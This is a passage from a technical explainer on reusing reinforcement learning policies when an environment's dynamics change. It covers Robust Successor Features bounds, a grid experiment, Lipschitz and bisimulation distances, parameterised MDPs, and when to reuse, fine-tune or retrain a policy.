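The bounds above assume that a wrong transition can cost the entire future reward. Often it costs much less, because the states are about equally good. The appendix of *Robust Successor Features* proves a version that replaces R/(1−γ) with the largest action value of the stored policy in its old environment. Subtracting the midpoint, as in the simulation lemma, improves this further. If D is the difference between the highest and lowest state values of the stored policy in the old environment, then

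loss ≤ (2ε_R + γε_T D)/(1−γ).

The owner already knows D. For (a,c) at x = 0.6, the two states were worth 8.84 and 9.16, so D is only 0.32. The table below gives the bounds for reusing (a,c), with ε_T = 2y. The last column uses R = 0.8, the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.

| y | Value of (a,c) | Loss | Bound using D | Mastin and Jaillet's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.85 | 0 | 0.57 | 7.6 |
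| 0.5 | 8.07 | 0 | 2.8 | 13.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.17 | 0.83 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 6.30 | 1.70 | 5.7 | 14.4 |

No policy can lose more than 8 here, so most of the last column is uninformative. The bound using D is of little use when one state is far worse than the rest, such as a cliff edge or a crash, because D is then large whether or not the changed transitions lead to that state. Applying the old values to each changed transition separately would show whether they do.

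### Successor features for changing dynamics

*Robust Successor Features* extends GPI to tasks that differ in both rewards and dynamics. It assumes that both are linear in known features:

- the reward for moving from s to s′ under action a is φ(s,a,s′)·w, and
- the probability of that move is χ(s,a,s′)·p, where χ is a vector of transition features and p is a vector of non-negative weights that sum to 1.

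In the simplest case, each component of χ is the transition model of one base environment, and p gives the weights for mixing them. The modified two-state example has this form, with base environments y = 0 and y = 1 and weights p = (1−y, y). Any finite family of MDPs fits if there are enough features, so the assumption is restrictive only when there are few features.

For a policy trained with reward weights z and dynamics q, the method stores a matrix τ(s,a) instead of the vector ψ(s,a). The matrix has a row for each transition feature and a column for each reward feature. At new weights w and dynamics p, the estimated value of an action is p·τ(s,a)w, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate under any stored policy.

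This estimate uses the new dynamics for the next transition and the old dynamics q for all later ones. Consider the two-state example at x = 0.6, with a library that holds only (a,c), trained at y = 0. Ordinary GPI takes action a at every y because its stored values never change. The corrected estimate lowers the value of a as y rises, so the agent switches to b once y passes 0.70, but it should switch at 0.53. Between 0.53 and 0.70, the agent loses up to 0.5 because it underestimates how often the process will get stuck again later.

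### The theorem term by term

Let κ be an upper bound on the difference between the next-state distributions of a stored task and the new one. The paper uses κ = min(L‖p − q‖, 2), where L is the largest sum of ‖χ(s,a,s′)‖ over next states. Let κ_max be the largest κ in the library, and ρ the largest error in the learned matrices τ. The loss is at most the sum of four terms, with the stored task (z,q) chosen to minimize the first two.

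| Term | At γ = 0.9 | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| 2φ_max‖w − z‖/(1−γ) | 20φ_max‖w − z‖ | that task has the new weights |
| 2φ_max‖z‖κ/(1−γ)² | 200φ_max‖z‖κ | that task has the new dynamics |
| 2γφ_max‖w‖κ_max/(1−γ)³ | 1800φ_max‖w‖κ_max | every stored task has the new dynamics |
| 2‖w‖ρ/(1−γ) | 20‖w‖ρ | the learned matrices are exact |

With shared dynamics, κ and κ_max are zero and the result reduces to the reward-only bound of Barreto and colleagues.

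The terms with ‖w − z‖ and κ are small if just one stored task is close to the new one in both weights and dynamics. The term with κ_max is harder to keep small because any stored policy can determine the agent's action. A policy from a very different environment may have a high estimated value that it can't achieve in the new one, and GPI would choose its actions.

The coefficient of 1800 makes this term dominate. No policy can lose more than 2φ_max‖w‖/(1−γ), which is 20φ_max‖w‖ at γ = 0.9, so the theorem's bound is informative only if κ_max is below 20/1800, about 0.011. At that limit, the transition distributions of the two environments differ in only about half a percent of their probability at any step. At γ = 0.99, the limit on κ_max falls to 0.0001.

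The owner can reduce this term in two ways. The theorem holds for any set of stored tasks, so the owner can leave out those with distant dynamics, at the risk of losing the one with the closest weights. The owner can also re-evaluate the stored policies under the new dynamics, which removes the κ_max term because it comes entirely from out-of-date values. The remaining dynamics term, with coefficient 200, allows a κ of up to 0.1.

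### The grid experiment

The paper tests the method on a three-by-four grid with one blocked cell. One terminal cell gives a reward of 1, another gives −1, and every step carries a small penalty. The agent moves in its chosen direction with a fixed probability and otherwise slips sideways. The best route runs past the −1 cell when slips are rare, but a longer route is safer when they are common.

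The full method and a universal successor feature network were each trained on four environments, one for each combination of reliability (0.65 or 0.95) and step reward (−0.02 or −0.2). Two reduced versions of the method were each trained on two environments that differed only in rewards or only in dynamics. The agents were tested on 620 combinations of reliability and step reward and were given the true parameters. Accuracy is the share of states in which the agent's action matches the optimal policy.

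| Method | Mean error in action values | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Reduced version, only rewards vary | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Reduced version, only dynamics vary | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version trained only on varying dynamics had the worst value estimates but the second-best policies. An error that shifts all the action values in a state equally doesn't change which action is best, so the average error in the values is a poor guide to the loss. Accuracy is only a little better, because it counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions as heavily as a step into the bad cell.

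The universal network was most accurate at a reliability slightly below 0.8, the average of its training environments. It had no input for the dynamics, so it could only learn a compromise. This shows that information about the dynamics helps, but not that the matrix τ is the best way to use it. A network with p as an ordinary extra input would have been a more informative comparison.

The theorem cannot explain the good results. Every test environment differs from at least one training environment by 0.15 or more in reliability, which makes the difference between next-state distributions at least 0.3. The theorem would cover a difference this large only if the discount factor were below about 0.58.

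In a second test, the agents had to estimate the weights and dynamics from experience. Over the first 50 steps, robust successor features adapted in all the new environments, the alternatives adapted in only some, and an agent that learned from scratch hardly improved.

### Other measures of closeness

*Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires both environments to have the same states and actions, but not a linear model. For each state and action, Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues add the difference in reward to γ times the sum of the changes in next-state probabilities, each weighted by the old optimal value of that next state. An equation similar to Bellman's accumulates these differences over future steps. They prove that the optimal action values in the two environments differ by no more than the resulting total.

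To learn a new task, their agent adds the distance to the old optimal values to get an upper limit on the new ones, and explores only where that limit is still promising. For states and actions it has not yet explored, it assumes the largest possible difference, so it can start before it knows the new environment. The limits are valid with high probability, and when they are, the agent needs no more experience than one that starts from scratch.

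The method was tested on an 11-by-11 grid where the goal rewards and the chance of slipping varied between tasks. The agent began to benefit from earlier experience on the second task. An earlier method, which takes the maximum of the values from past tasks, needed 12 tasks to do so.

The distance can be much too large when values are high everywhere. In the two-state example with x = 0.6 and y = 0.1, it assigns 1.62 to the changed transition of action a because it counts the values of both states in full. The change moves a tenth of the probability between two states whose values differ by 0.32, so its effect on value is only 0.03. One sign of this problem is that the distance grows when a constant is added to every reward.

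Bisimulation metrics avoid it by weighting each shift in transition probability by how different the two destination states are. Two states are close if every action gives them similar rewards and leads to states that are also close. Lobel and Parr note that these metrics can compare MDPs with entirely different state spaces, which none of the bounds above can do. Lecarpentier and colleagues object that a transfer method based on such a metric needs complete models of both environments and can leave the agent worse off than learning from scratch.

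### Families with a parameter

A different approach is to describe the whole family by a few parameters, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. In a hidden-parameter MDP, the transition probabilities depend on a parameter that changes between episodes. The agent cannot observe this parameter and has to infer it from the transitions it sees.

Ingebrand and colleagues learn a set of basis functions from many environments. They describe a new environment by its coefficients on these functions, which are simple averages over observed transitions, and give the coefficients to the policy as an input. The description extends to unseen dynamics if these are linear combinations of the training dynamics. On a simulated running robot with hidden parameters, the method predicted the next state with 37.5% less squared error than a transformer. The method has no bound on the loss, and it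 needs data from the new environment before the policy can adapt. They leave open how to collect that data safely.

In a contextual MDP, the agent sees the relevant information at the start of each episode. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a patient's baseline measurements, which may predict the response to treatment. If the dynamics are only assumed to vary smoothly with these measurements, the experience needed grows exponentially with their number, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this. As with a grid of training weights, the number of cases multiplies with each dimension, so ten measurements at three levels each give 59,049 kinds of patient. Because smoothness alone can require too much data, the paper also studies a linear version, in which the context determines how a finite set of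 MDPs is mixed, and gives an algorithm with a guarantee for it. The linear assumption is stronger and may be false.

### When values and policies vary continuously

For finite MDPs with a fixed discount factor, the simulation lemma shows that a policy's value is continuous in the transition probabilities. V* is the maximum of finitely many such values, so it is continuous too. The optimal policy can still change abruptly, as it does at y = 0.53 in the two-state example.

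Infinite state spaces need further conditions. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, consider a single parameter that may affect the costs, the transitions, the available actions and the user's attitude to risk. If all of these vary continuously with the state, the action and the parameter, the optimal value does too. The proof uses Berge's theorem, as in the case of changing weights. They prove only that the optimal policy is lower semicontinuous, which still allows jumps. Under stronger conditions, they explicitly bound how fast the value can change.

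The conditions can fail if an action becomes unavailable at some parameter value, for example when a battery falls below the charge needed for a trip. Even when they hold, a small change in the dynamics can greatly change the value. In Lobel and Parr's example with γ = 0.9999, a leak of 0.001 per step reduces the value from 10,000 to about 909. The value is continuous in the leak but falls extremely steeply near zero.

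### Reuse, fine-tune or retrain

Directly measuring the distance between environments takes a lot of data. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, the estimated next-state distribution after n visits is off by about 0.8/√n on average, so confirming that a mismatch is below 0.011 would take more than 5,000 visits to every state-action pair. Running the stored policy a few dozen times, where that is safe, usually takes less data and is more informative.

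The return from those runs doesn't by itself show the loss from reusing a policy, though. At y = 0.5, the return of (a,c) drops from 9 to 8.07, but the policy is still optimal. A policy can also become suboptimal without any change in its return. If a new road opens, a policy that never uses it has exactly the same return as before, while the best policy may have a much higher one.

The owner therefore also needs an upper limit on the value retraining could achieve. If the rewards are unchanged, one such limit is the old optimal value plus γε_T D/(2(1−γ)). In the two-state example at y = 0.1, the limit is 9.28 and the stored policy earns 8.85. Retraining can gain at most 0.43, so if it costs more than that, the owner should keep the policy. At y = 1, the limit is 11.84 and the policy earns 6.3, so the possible gain is at most 5.54, which is large enough to justify investigating further.

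That closer look starts with a model of the new transitions, estimated mainly where they seem to have changed:

1. Solve for the stored policies' successor features under the new model.
2. Test changes of a single action, as before. If none would earn more, the owner can keep the policy.
3. If a better action exists in only a few states, change it there, evaluate the policy again and repeat. With an accurate model, this ends at an optimal policy.
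4. If better actions exist almost everywhere, solve the problem again from the beginning.

At y = 1, the check yields one improvement, switching from a to b in state 1, which recovers the whole loss of 1.7.

When the policy is a neural network and there is no usable model of the environment, fine-tuning has no such guarantee. Starting from an old policy can be worse than starting from scratch, as Mehta and colleagues found for changed weights. To choose between the two, one can train a policy from each starting point on the same small budget and continue with whichever improves faster. If the environment changes again before either could finish training, there is no time to identify the new dynamics, and the remaining option is a single policy chosen for the worst plausible case.
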